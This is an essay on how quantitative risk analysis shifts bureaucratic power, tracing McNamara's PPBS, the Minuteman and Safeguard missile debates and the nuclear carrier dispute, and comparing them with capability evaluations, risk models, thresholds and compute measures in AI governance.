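# Quantitative risk analysis as a bureaucratic weapon in future AI governance

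## How PPBS and systems analysis worked, and their counterparts in AI governance

Quantitative risk analysis estimates in numbers how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do. Governments use it, along with the closely related comparison of costs and effects, to choose weapons, license nuclear reactors and, more recently, decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems to restrict. Good calculations can improve these decisions, but they can also change who makes them, because an official with an accepted method and a table of figures can overrule people who rely only on rank and experience.

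The best-known case is the US Department of Defense under Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, where a small civilian staff used cost-effectiveness studies to take choices about forces and weapons away from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Many generals and admirals saw this as a grab for control, while McNamara's analysts thought they were ending a wasteful way of doing business. AI companies and government agencies now dispute test results, risk estimates and counts of computing power, and their figures raise the same suspicion of a grab for control.

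### The Pentagon before McNamara

During the Second World War the United States had no single military budget. Lieutenant General Joseph McNarney told a House committee in 1944 that the Army and the Navy each asked for what it felt it must have, and that no agency coordinated the two requests (Lofgren, 2017, *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition*). Congress brought the services under one department between 1947 and 1949, but until 1962 each service still developed and defended its own budget, and the Secretary of Defense played a limited part in reviewing it (McCaffery and Jones, 2005, *Reform of Program Budgeting in the Department of Defense*).

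Two economists at RAND, an Air Force research contractor, described the results shortly before one of them, Alain Enthoven, went to work for McNamara. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compared a military service to a college student living on his father's money. The student asks for law books one day and a car the next, rather than dividing a fixed income among his wants, and how much he gets depends on how he asks. A service that gave up a weak project had no assurance of keeping the money for a better one, so it held on to the project. The services faced budget officials who guarded the total but had no measure of military effectiveness. When these officials needed something to cut, they often picked the program whose defender showed the least determination.

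The services argued in terms of "requirements", meaning stated numbers of aircraft, ships or men that the country needed whatever the cost. In 1956 Senator Barry Goldwater urged the Air Force to write down what it wanted and "let the money take care of itself". Enthoven and Rowen thought this was a poor way to plan but a very good way to bargain, because a service could present any cut as a threat to national security.

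When McNamara took office in January 1961, military planners thought in missions, units and weapons, while budget officials kept their accounts under personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement, and construction. According to the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, McNamara believed that these procedures kept a Secretary from defining alternatives and choosing among them. He also considered the services parochial and the Joint Chiefs' advice a set of lowest-common-denominator compromises. President Kennedy shared this distrust and, according to McCaffery and Jones, ordered McNamara to take planning and budgeting out of military hands.

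### From program to decision

The remedy was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), which tied multi-year plans and costs to military purposes instead of to each service's accounts. Its chief designer was Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division before becoming McNamara's comptroller. Hammond (1968) points out in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration* that few of the techniques were new. Hitch's people had refined some of them to an unusual degree and combined them, so that officials making decisions about current operations could see the effects on programs four or five years away.

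The procedure began by regrouping everything the department did into programs. *The New Defense Programming Concept*, a law-journal article of the period, lists nine major ones: strategic retaliatory forces, continental air and missile defense, general purpose forces, airlift and sealift, reserve and guard forces, research and development, general support, civil defense, and military assistance. Navy missile submarines and Air Force bombers were now under one heading, so anyone could ask which did the job more cheaply.

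The department next drew up a five-year plan, which recorded the approved forces for each program and projected their costs over that period. This made it harder to win approval for a weapon by showing only the first payment. A service that wanted a change above a set size had to submit a formal proposal, which McNamara personally approved or refused.

He relied on systems analysis to choose among proposals. An analyst stated the objective, listed different ways to achieve it, estimated what each would cost and accomplish, wrote down the assumptions, and then varied the uncertain ones to see whether the ranking changed. Enthoven led the civilian staff that did this work, the Office of Systems Analysis, whose present-day successor is the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). The staff made its own cost estimates instead of accepting those of the services. Enthoven explained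 in *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, that a weapon that is a good deal at five billion dollars may be a very bad one at forty billion.

The analysts' conclusions went into a Draft Presidential Memorandum, a paper in McNamara's name that set out the options for one class of forces, the calculations and a recommendation. McNamara sent the draft to the services and the Joint Chiefs for comment. They objected in writing, his staff replied or amended the draft, and he made the decision on which the budget was based. He then expected the objections to stop, telling the *New York Times* in 1964 that "we all must close ranks and support it". The comment period was therefore the services' main chance to contest a figure inside the department, though they could also contest it in Congress.

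Enthoven and his deputy K. Wayne Smith later defended the system in a book, *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Enthoven went on to teach, gives the six ideas on which it rested. In paraphrase:

1. Decide by explicit criteria of national interest, not by compromise among institutions.
2. Consider needs and costs at the same time.
3. Make major decisions by choosing among explicit, balanced and feasible alternatives.
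4. Give the Secretary an active analytic staff that supplies relevant data and an unbiased view.
5. Use a multiyear plan of forces and money to project the consequences of present decisions.
6. Rest major decisions on open and explicit analysis, available to all parties.

McNamara sometimes described the system differently, saying that strategy derived from foreign policy, forces from strategy and the budget from forces. Enthoven and Smith called that top-down order mistaken, because nobody can sensibly choose a strategy before knowing roughly what it costs. There is also some tension between having the analysts work for the Secretary and treating their analysis as belonging to everyone.

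Suppose a war plan calls for 60,000 tons of equipment to reach a distant ally within thirty days, and the Air Force says it needs 120 transport aircraft. Given only that figure, Congress can pay for all 120 or leave the ally exposed. A systems analyst instead asks how much more equipment each batch of forty aircraft would deliver on time. The later batches add less because the ally's airfields become crowded.

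| Aircraft | Total cost | Tons delivered in 30 days | Cost of each extra ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2 billion | 30,000 | about $67,000 |
| 80 | $4 billion | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| 120 | $6 billion | 60,000 | $200,000 |

Now suppose that for $1 billion the Army could store 10,000 tons in the ally's country before any war. That is $100,000 a ton, the same as the average for the full fleet of 120 aircraft, so the two options look equal if the analyst compares averages. But the last forty aircraft cost $200,000 for each ton they add. Eighty aircraft and a depot would deliver the same 60,000 tons for $5 billion, which is $1 billion less. The analyst can also ask whether the last 10,000 tons are worth buying at all, which is not open to question if the tonnage is treated as a requirement.

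The Air Force has a good reply, however. War might break out in any of three countries. Depots in all three would cost $3 billion, while forty aircraft that could fly to any of them would cost $2 billion. The Air Force has changed the answer by changing the criterion, the measure used to judge the alternatives, without correcting any arithmetic.

### How analysis moves power

To see who gains from a calculation, it helps to ask who chooses the criterion, who holds the data, who must prove the case, and who may check the work.

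Before 1961 the budget officials had no criterion of military worth. Systems analysis gave the civilians one, which increased their authority but also created a danger. James Schlesinger, another RAND economist and later Secretary of Defense, observed in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that analysts can usually express costs in money, while objectives may be many, incommensurable and a matter of judgment. A cost-benefit study can then become a comparison of costs alone, which favors the cheaper option even if it is a depot in the wrong country, as in the airlift example.

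"Knowledge is a form of power," Schlesinger wrote, and he expected many agencies to hide some of their information and release much of the rest in distorted form. McNamara's staff had an unusual advantage because researchers had spent years collecting and studying defense data before 1961. Enthoven added to this advantage by getting his analysts clearances for the basic intelligence data, so they could study it themselves.

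The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, and it usually was, because no one could observe how a nuclear force would perform in a war. Under the requirements approach, whoever proposed a cut had to show that the country would still be safe. Once McNamara had an approved five-year program, a service that wanted to add something had to show that its proposal beat the alternatives. Given the same uncertain facts, the requirements approach tends to produce more weapons than McNamara's.

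Checking an analysis requires someone with the skill to find errors and a reason to look for them. Enthoven and Rowen argued in 1961 that the rival services met both conditions. Their example was the congressional hearings on the Air Force's B-36 bomber and the Navy's large carriers, where experts attacked each service's program. They noted that self-interested criticism at least has the advantage of being persistent. A service could go further and answer the Secretary's study with a counter-analysis of its own. Schlesinger doubted that superiors would check an analysis unprompted. In his experience, they asked searching questions about the data only when they disliked the conclusion.

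There is plenty of evidence that McNamara wanted PPBS as a means of control. *Civilian Control*, a chapter of the book *"I Made Mistakes"*, presents his budget reforms as part of an effort to erode the services' autonomy, and quotes his recollection that overruling even a unanimous recommendation of the Chiefs "didn't bother me in the slightest". McCaffery and Jones conclude that the initial motive for PPBS had as much to do with control and politics as with rational planning. Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019) reports that Roland McKean, who wrote with Hitch the book that set out the ideas behind PPBS, soon came to fear that the system could lend itself to central control, the suppression of alternatives and the neglect of costs and uncertainties.

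The TFX fighter dispute shows how quickly an argument about merits could become one about authority. McNamara insisted that the Air Force and the Navy buy the same aircraft to save money, and his office chose General Dynamics to build it although the services had recommended Boeing. When the Senate opened an investigation, his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote to the White House that the facts alone would not win the argument, and that the administration had to shift the debate from the merits, "which the public is incapable of deciding", to whether officers and weapons makers would dominate civilian officials. The letter was awkward for a department that professed open and explicit analysis.

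The first argument for the other reading is legal. Congress had strengthened the Secretary's authority over the services in the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, and Hitch recalled that McNamara meant to be the kind of Secretary President Eisenhower had in mind when he sought that act. The old bargaining also worked badly because, as Enthoven and Rowen explained, it rewarded services for asking for money and penalized them for saving it. And the Pentagon kept PPBS after McNamara left, with much of the system intact, although Melvin Laird, the second Secretary after him, returned a good deal of initiative to the services. The extension to civilian departments that President Johnson announced in August 1965 went unevenly. The system's survival in the Pentagon is some evidence that it was useful, though later Secretaries may also have valued the control it gave them.

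The two readings overlap because a Secretary with legal authority over the budget can use little of it without a way to compare programs, so better information and more control were bound to arrive together. Schlesinger went further, arguing that officials in many parts of government already knew how to save money but interest groups stopped them. He recommended using analysis there as "a political instrument" to loosen those constraints. Whether somebody used a study to win a fight therefore matters less than whether the losing side could see the assumptions, test them, and change the decision when the study was wrong.

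### The instruments of AI governance

Risk management for AI borrows its general procedure from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, before measuring anything, an organization sets the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Much of the process then relies on four instruments.

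A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, usually in a dangerous domain such as cyberattack or biology. Testers might place the model in a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in. Like estimates of weapon performance in the 1960s, the score substitutes for evidence about harmful events that nobody has observed. It also depends on the tester's choices. Ziosi and colleagues note that what AI systems can do varies with context, prompting and connected tools, so a company and an agency can test the same model honestly and report different results.

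A risk model (as distinct from the AI model whose risk it estimates) is a calculation that turns a chain of events leading to harm into a probability and a size of loss. Consider an invented chain: a 10 percent chance that a capable group attempts a certain attack in a given year, a 20 percent chance that the AI gives it decisive help, and a 5 percent chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a probability of one in a thousand. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose a second analyst makes each of the three probabilities three times as high. None of these changes looks outlandish, but together they raise the expected loss to $270 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without stable scientific consensus, so both analysts may find respectable support.

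A threshold is a level of capability, risk or computing power at which duties or restrictions begin. Companies can know in advance which rules apply to them, and the regulator doesn't have to argue every case afresh. But a threshold is somewhat like the old "requirement", because a small difference in a score can bring a whole set of duties into force without anyone having to ask what the last increment of safety costs. The criterion may also be hard to inspect. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the US government uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".

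Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training starts, which makes it convenient for a law that has to apply before anyone can test the finished model. McNamara's analysts would have been uneasy with this measure, because Schlesinger named attention to outputs rather than inputs as a guiding principle of systems analysis. Compute is an input, and it is only loosely related to what a model can do.

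### Where the comparison is weak

McNamara's opponents in the military services worked for him, so he could order them to hand over their figures, but his staff still had to make its own estimates. Private companies hold most of the expertise and data on advanced AI. They own the models, keep the records of their use and employ many of the people best able to test the models. A regulator needs a statute or the company's agreement to get access to any of this. A company with a product to sell has at least as strong a motive to hide and distort information as agencies inside one government could be expected to have, and its lawyers can contest the regulator's demands.

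AI governance also has no common budget to divide. In the Pentagon, money spent on bombers could have gone to submarines, so analysts had a natural unit of comparison and each service had a reason to attack the others' claims. Enthoven and Rowen thought the fear of losing money to another service motivated the services more than the Soviet Union did. When a government delays an AI model, no fixed sum goes to anyone else. The developer and would-be users bear the losses, which fall outside the regulator's accounts, and the benefit is preventing a harm that might never have happened anyway. Competing AI companies have some reason to expose one another's weak safety claims, but they may all prefer a lenient test.

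McNamara also benefited from centralized decision-making. Schlesinger stressed that the Defense Department settled disputes over defense money internally, with Congress having only nominal influence on how it was divided, and warned that the Pentagon might therefore be an inexact model for civilian agencies. Decisions about AI are even more scattered, because several agencies, legislatures, courts and AI companies each control part of them. An analyst who persuades one may find that another has adopted a different criterion.

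## Nuclear missiles and missile defence: force calculations in the 1960s

McNamara's analysts made their most complete calculations about long-range nuclear weapons. In late 1961, officials reviewing the Pentagon's plans for President Kennedy found that it had a rigorous argument for the number of missiles but not yet for the number of Army divisions. McNamara used that argument against the Air Force, which wanted many more missiles, and then had to defend it against White House advisers who wanted fewer. In 1969, scientists on both sides of the debate over President Nixon's Safeguard missile defense system used similar arithmetic in public, when the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system.

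### The number of Minuteman missiles

The Air Force planned to keep most of its Minuteman missiles, which were land-based and intercontinental, in hardened underground silos. In September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile ones. The forces the services requested, including extra submarines for the Navy, would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than the $31 billion McNamara proposed to spend.

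McNamara compared what his force and the services' larger force could each destroy after a Soviet surprise attack, under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. In each case, the two forces would destroy the same share of Soviet urban industry in 1967, and even in the pessimistic case that share was 68 percent. He concluded that the larger force ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and wasn't worth the money. His figures for military targets gave this conclusion less support. In the pessimistic case, his force would destroy 7 percent of the Soviet support airfields and 43 percent of the unprotected intercontinental missile sites, while the services' force would destroy 78 and 97 percent. McNamara considered that case improbable, and the gaps were much smaller in the median case. Still, the larger force would destroy more in at least one of the three cases for every type of target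 except cities and naval bases.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, attacked the reasoning as well as the number. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), he complained that McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence", a force that could retaliate against Soviet cities and do little else, but then recommended a posture that largely contradicted that rejection.

The other services had little reason to help LeMay. For the next year's budget the Army and the Navy both recommended 100 more Minutemen, which was McNamara's figure, while the Air Force recommended 600. The Navy wanted 160 more of its own Polaris submarine missiles, and the Air Force recommended none. Enthoven and Rowen had expected rival services to expose each other's weak claims, and in this case the rivalry left the Air Force without the other services' support for its largest request.

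Kennedy's reviewers accepted McNamara's case against a bigger force. Taylor gave the views of the White House staff, the Secretary of State and the Budget Bureau in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961). He called the analysis "impressively logical" and said it had convinced everyone who reviewed it. But most of them thought it also supported a smaller force than McNamara planned. He wanted 41 missile submarines, which would threaten 200 Soviet cities. The reviewers asked why the 29 already on order, which would threaten about 150, would not be enough.

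### Assured destruction

An analyst can't say how many missiles are enough without stating how much they must destroy. By 1963 McNamara had a criterion for this, which he called assured destruction. Even under pessimistic assumptions, the American forces that survived a Soviet first strike had to be able to kill enough people and destroy enough industry that no rational Soviet government would choose to attack.

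The required amount of destruction was a matter of judgment. In November 1963 McNamara put it at 30 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith later gave 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. In a passage quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they called this a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted, and did not present it as a finding about what Soviet leaders feared.

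Their book, *How Much Is Enough?*, has a table of what American warheads would do if they reached their targets. The first two levels of attack are enough to show the pattern:

| Delivered warheads (one-megaton equivalents) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Gain from doubling | 6 points | 13 points |

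The second hundred warheads destroy less than a quarter as much industry as the first hundred, because the first have already hit the most valuable targets. Two hundred warheads satisfy the criterion in Enthoven and Smith's version. Adding more still increases the damage, but by much less for the money spent.

This was a strong argument against Air Force requests. Once enough warheads could survive a Soviet attack and reach their targets, a general who wanted several hundred more missiles had to show why those warheads might fail, or name another purpose for the new ones. The obvious purpose was to destroy Soviet missiles before launch, but McNamara calculated that even with 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion worth of defenses, the United States could not keep its own casualties in a nuclear war below 30 million.

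White House officials then used the criterion against McNamara. In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the director of the Budget Bureau, wanted to slow the Minuteman program. Gordon (1963), in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, attached a table from McNamara's own draft. It gives the damage that all American strategic forces could do in 1969, depending on how many Minutemen they included:

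| Minutemen | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the United States could meet the criterion of 30 and 50 percent without any Minutemen, using its submarines, bombers and other missiles. In the pessimistic case, it would fall one percentage point short on population with 950 Minutemen. McNamara nevertheless wanted 1,200. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963) reports that McNamara had already rejected the Budget Bureau's cuts at a meeting on 27 November. The question went to President Johnson, and Gordon listed four arguments he expected to hear against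 his own position: the estimates were uncertain, the Air Force had already lost a good deal, the remaining Chiefs had agreed to McNamara's number, and Congress and the public might not accept a budget without a further build-up.

Gordon could make his case only because McNamara had written out the figures for several force sizes, including ones he didn't want. The old "requirements" would have given the Budget Bureau no comparable figures.

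Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, had gone through an earlier draft that October. In a note published by the Office of the Historian, he observed that McNamara had changed his reasons for the missiles every year. In 1961 they were for striking Soviet military targets, in 1962 for limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 for assured destruction. Over those three years the estimated number of the most urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750, while the planned total of American ballistic missiles began at 1,987 and ended at 1,972. Kaysen suggested that the missile totals might be the lowest McNamara thought the services would accept. He expected Enthoven to answer by offering "to change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

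The two drafts of McNamara's table give some support to this suspicion. In the August draft, which Kaysen read, 950 Minutemen clearly failed the later test in the pessimistic case, destroying 25 percent of the population and 45 percent of industry, while 1,200 just passed it with 30 and 51 percent. In the November draft, which Gordon used, 1,000 missiles achieved the same result as the earlier 1,200, but McNamara still recommended 1,200.

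Kaysen also asked how far to insure against the pessimistic case, which combined six bad outcomes, such as larger Soviet forces and less reliable American ones. If each was as likely as the expected outcome, the chance of all six together was one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. That calculation assumes the six were independent, but a Soviet government that built more missiles than expected might also have built more shelters, so the true chance could have been higher.

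An official whose main criterion was instead to limit damage could reasonably have bought the extra missiles. By Kaysen's figures, going from 950 to 1,200 would cost about $1 billion over five years and, with good fallout shelters and enough warning, would reduce American casualties in a war from 84.5 million to 81 million. He thought this a fairly small difference. But even if the chance of such a war was only one in a hundred, the extra missiles would prevent an expected 35,000 casualties, at less than $30,000 each.

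Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave a more political account in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986). He first wanted to keep to the 200 missiles in Eisenhower's plan, then he and Kaysen settled on 400. When they argued the matter in front of Kennedy, McNamara said he could not ask Congress for fewer than 1,000 "and not get murdered", and Kennedy accepted this. The preceding election campaign had been full of talk about a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

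Wiesner had lost the argument and was recalling it twenty-five years later. He also repeated a rumor that the Air Force wanted 30,000 Minutemen, more than ten times the number in McNamara's memorandum. But the 1,000 in his story matches the 900 fixed and 100 mobile missiles of September 1961, and Kaysen drew a similar conclusion during the dispute. Elsewhere in the interview, which is in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Wiesner gave the analysts some credit. He thought their arguments and options had helped move McNamara from a force that could strike first to one for retaliation when he came down to 1,000.

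The calculation was more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of missiles than for choosing the number. McNamara could use it to justify refusing most of what the Air Force wanted, and Kennedy's reviewers found it convincing, although some, like Wiesner, already preferred a smaller force. But it could not justify 1,200 missiles over 950, or rule out 400. Congress and the Chiefs set the lower limit, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minutemen. The system was meant to replace compromise among institutions with explicit criteria, so this was only a partial success, though it probably saved several billion dollars.

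### From Sentinel to Safeguard

The analysts had less influence over missile defense. The Office of Systems Analysis had estimated that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of Americans and Soviets whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52. In January 1967 President Johnson met with McNamara, the Joint Chiefs, and every current and former presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director. He asked whether a defense against a Soviet attack would work and whether to build it. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) reports that the experts unanimously said no.

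That September McNamara announced a lighter system, Sentinel, to protect the country against a possible Chinese attack. Paul Doty, a Harvard scientist who had followed the issue for years, noted that the government had never published its reasons. Wiesner thought Johnson was protecting himself from Republican criticism before an election.

Opposition grew when the Army began to acquire land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. Many experts who had failed to stop the decision from inside the government joined citizens' groups against it, and the Army looked for experts to defend it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter that sided with the critics, quotes a letter from Army Secretary Stanley Resor to the Secretary of Defense. Resor wanted replies to the critics to come "preferably" from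 scientists outside the government, and promised those who wrote in support of Sentinel "all possible assistance".

In March 1969 President Nixon conceded that a defense of American cities could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out Soviet attack. He proposed using essentially the same equipment mainly to protect Minuteman silos, and renamed the system Safeguard. This changed the criterion from saving people to saving missiles. It also weakened the old objection that Moscow might see a defense of cities as preparation for a first strike, because defending missiles meant for retaliation seemed harder to call provocative.

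### Wohlstetter against Rathjens

Senators now had to judge whether Minuteman would become vulnerable, whether Safeguard could protect it, and whether the system was worth having for political reasons, such as bargaining with the Soviet Union over arms control. Doty observed that supporters focused on the danger to Minuteman and opponents on Safeguard's defects.

The danger came from the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. The administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 of them by the mid-1970s, each with three warheads, for a total of 1,260. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported that John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, used figures of 500 missiles and 1,500 warheads, and said that possibly fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive.

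Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned strategist and the most active outside witness for Safeguard, estimated that 5 percent of the Minutemen would survive. George Rathjens of MIT, who had earlier run a weapons-evaluation division, estimated 25 percent or more. In a force of 1,000, 50 missiles would survive by Wohlstetter's estimate and at least 250 by Rathjens's.

If one warhead has a probability p of destroying a silo, and n warheads attack the silo independently, the chance that the silo survives is (1 − p)^n. Suppose that 1,000 silos are each attacked by one warhead. If p is 75 percent, 250 silos survive, and if p is 95 percent, 50 survive. With two warheads per silo, about 63 survive at 75 percent and two or three at 95 percent. Both men took more variables into account, but Doty thought that high school mathematics was enough for the calculation and that the same assumptions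 would have given them the same result.

The probability p depends on whether the Soviet missile works, whether the warhead lands close enough, and whether its explosion is strong enough to break open the silo. Nobody in Washington could observe these things. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who also opposed Safeguard, told the Senate that the rival estimates differed only in their assumptions about the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the hardness of the silos and how the Soviets would choose their targets.

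The last of these depended largely on a tactic called reprogramming, in which the attacker notices that a missile has failed and quickly sends another to the same target. Suppose the Soviets attack 1,000 silos, 80 percent of their warheads arrive in working order, and each working warhead has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. Each warhead assigned then has a 76 percent chance of destroying its target. If the Soviets assign 1,260 warheads in advance, two to each of 260 silos and one to each of the other 740, about 193 silos (19 percent) survive. If they can detect and replace every failure, they need about 1,250 warheads to get one working warhead to each silo, and only 50 silos (5 percent) survive.

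Wohlstetter testified that methods for reprogramming standby missiles were well known. Rathjens replied that he knew of no reason to believe the Soviet Union used them, and he did not think the United States did either. Doty pointed out that the attacker would have to pick standby missiles and switch their targeting instructions within seconds, and would need many test firings to have confidence in the result. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised three presidents and stayed out of the public debate, considered reprogramming feasible in principle, but said anyone planning a first strike would want enough warheads to put two on every silo.

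A senator could accept Wohlstetter's 5 percent and still not know whether to buy Safeguard. Rathjens conceded in his testimony that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some time in the 1970s, but argued that Safeguard would then add very little protection. According to Doty, a force of 500 SS-9s happened to make the best case for the system. If there were far fewer, enough Minutemen would survive without it, and if there were many more, they could overwhelm the defense.

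Suppose Safeguard could stop 200 warheads. The Soviet Union could replace them with 67 more SS-9s, which would take about sixteen months at the administration's assumed rate of fifty missiles a year. It could also attack the few large radars the system depended on. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird acknowledged that the threat might grow considerably larger than Safeguard could handle, and the Pentagon began work on smaller, cheaper radars.

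Wohlstetter's side reasonably argued that a defense takes years to build, so a government that waits until the threat is certain may be too late. But the forecast for the mid-1970s was probably too gloomy. By December 1971, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had still not confirmed a Soviet test of the independently aimed warheads that the SS-9 would need.

### A professional society as judge

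Three months after the Senate vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to investigate the professional conduct of his opponents. Operations research uses mathematics to analyse how complex systems work, and the Society had about 8,000 members in universities, companies and government, including Wohlstetter. He asked it to look at the vulnerability of Minuteman and wrote that it need not consider the entire range of issues. The Society's council agreed within three days. The scientists under investigation refused to take part.

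In its 1971 report, the committee called testimony by Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations but accused Rathjens of overestimating how well the silos would withstand an attack. It criticized Wiesner for accusing Foster of raising an estimate of Soviet missiles from 500 to 600 to win support for the system, when the two numbers were for different years.

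Some of the criticism was correct. Rathjens had said that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets could replace all their failed missiles, but Wohlstetter had allowed for 15 percent of failures that they could not replace. Rathjens admitted the mistake. Howard Margolis, a defense analyst who had written a long account of the debate, thought Rathjens had at first overstated the case for Minuteman's safety. He added that Rathjens publicly retreated from this overstatement two months before the vote, which the committee did not mention. Another alleged error, the misreading of a Pentagon chart, did not affect the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate.

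The critics' biggest complaint was that the committee examined the danger to Minuteman at length but hardly considered whether Safeguard would work, which they regarded as the main question. The committee also accepted many of the Defense Department's assumptions. According to the Crimson, Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg said that they had based many calculations on information released by the administration, much of it "incorrect or incomplete". They could therefore be blamed for errors in data that the administration controlled.

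Doty found that the committee also applied different burdens of proof. Wohlstetter had offered no detailed evidence that the Soviets could reprogram their missiles, so the committee wrote nine pages suggesting how they might. The critics had also doubted that Soviet submarines could prevent a Minuteman launch by exploding warheads over the missile fields while other missiles destroyed American bombers on the ground. The committee required doubters to consider every reasonable version of this tactic and "demonstrate that none of them will succeed", which hardly any witness could do for a war that had never happened.

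The procedure further damaged the report's credibility. The Society had published no rules for such an inquiry and gave the accused none of the protections of a court. None of the six people the report criticized was a member of the Society, and Panofsky first learned of the investigation when he received the report. One committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate. Rathjens had earlier removed him from a position of responsibility, and Berger had resigned soon afterwards. The council voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped draft it. The five objected in writing to the Society's "quasi-judicial function". Philip Morse, the Society's first president, also protested publicly and threatened to leave.

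There was a case for some kind of check on expert witnesses, who can mislead senators without the time or training to test a calculation. Doty thought the general guidelines at the front of the report were sound. Some people with long policy experience but no special knowledge of missile defense read the report carefully and concluded that the scientists had performed badly. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, congratulated the Society's president and predicted that experts would be more careful before Congress in future. But the White House clearly also saw the report as useful publicity. Rumsfeld wrote that he was disappointed the weekly magazines had not picked up the story, and suggested "some follow-up work" there.

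Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions, all but one of the supporters of missile defense approved of the report, and all of the opponents were critical of it. The inquiry had changed almost no one's mind. Doty proposed instead that congressional committees hire small, balanced panels of respected scientists before a dispute began. The panels could help choose witnesses, question them, and require written answers when they disagreed.

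### The Senate vote

The decisive vote on Safeguard came in August 1969, when Nixon won by 51 to 50. There is no good evidence that the difference between 5 and 25 percent changed a vote, though with a margin that small, almost any influence on a single senator might have been enough. Senators also heard from constituents who did not want nuclear missiles near their homes and from an administration that wanted something to trade in arms talks. By then nearly all the experts had taken sides, so a senator could find a qualified witness for either view.

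The technical opposition made it easier to challenge the Pentagon. For a generation Congress had seldom refused a President a major weapon, but after scientists disputed the government's case in open hearings, half the Senate was prepared to do so.

*The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective on the affair, called the debate beneficial because it was the first in which the public heard the technological arguments in full.

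The critics' arguments had their clearest effect a year later, when the Senate took up the program again in 1970. They persuaded Senator John Stennis that the part of Safeguard meant to defend the whole country had serious shortcomings, and he took the lead in cutting it.

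## Nuclear-powered carriers: the Navy answers the Pentagon's analysts

General LeMay attacked McNamara's reasoning about missiles and lost. The Navy did better in a dispute over nuclear power for its aircraft carriers. McNamara refused its request for a nuclear-powered carrier in 1963, but the Navy then learned to do its own cost-effectiveness calculations, and within three years he was asking Congress for a nuclear carrier.

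### The refusal of 1963

The first nuclear-powered carrier, the *Enterprise*, joined the fleet in November 1961 at a cost of nearly $500 million. *Deciding to Buy* (Hodgson 2010), a study of weapons disputes between officers and civilians, shows that the Navy did not immediately seek a second. In 1960 it had asked Congress for an oil-fired carrier because it did not expect the added endurance of nuclear power to justify the higher cost.

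McNamara's analysts estimated that at 20 knots an oil-fired carrier could travel 8,000 miles without refueling and a nuclear one 475,000. But carriers also had to restock food, ammunition and aircraft fuel. Outside wartime, an oil-fired ship's own fuel lasted about as long as these other supplies, so a nuclear carrier would have to meet supply ships nearly as often. It also lost much of its advantage if its escorts burned oil. Nuclear power for three carriers and nine frigates (large escort ships) would add $642 million to the five-year program, enough to buy two more oil-fired carriers or seven more frigates. The analysts recommended a single nuclear task force for the time being.

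Congress authorized the next carrier, later named the *John F. Kennedy*, as an oil-fired ship. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of the Navy's reactors, set out to make it nuclear-powered. In December 1962 he asked the Navy's ship designers whether a new four-reactor plant would fit, and they said it would after considerable redesign. Navy Secretary Fred Korth wrote to McNamara in support, as did Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that shared control of reactor development with the Pentagon.

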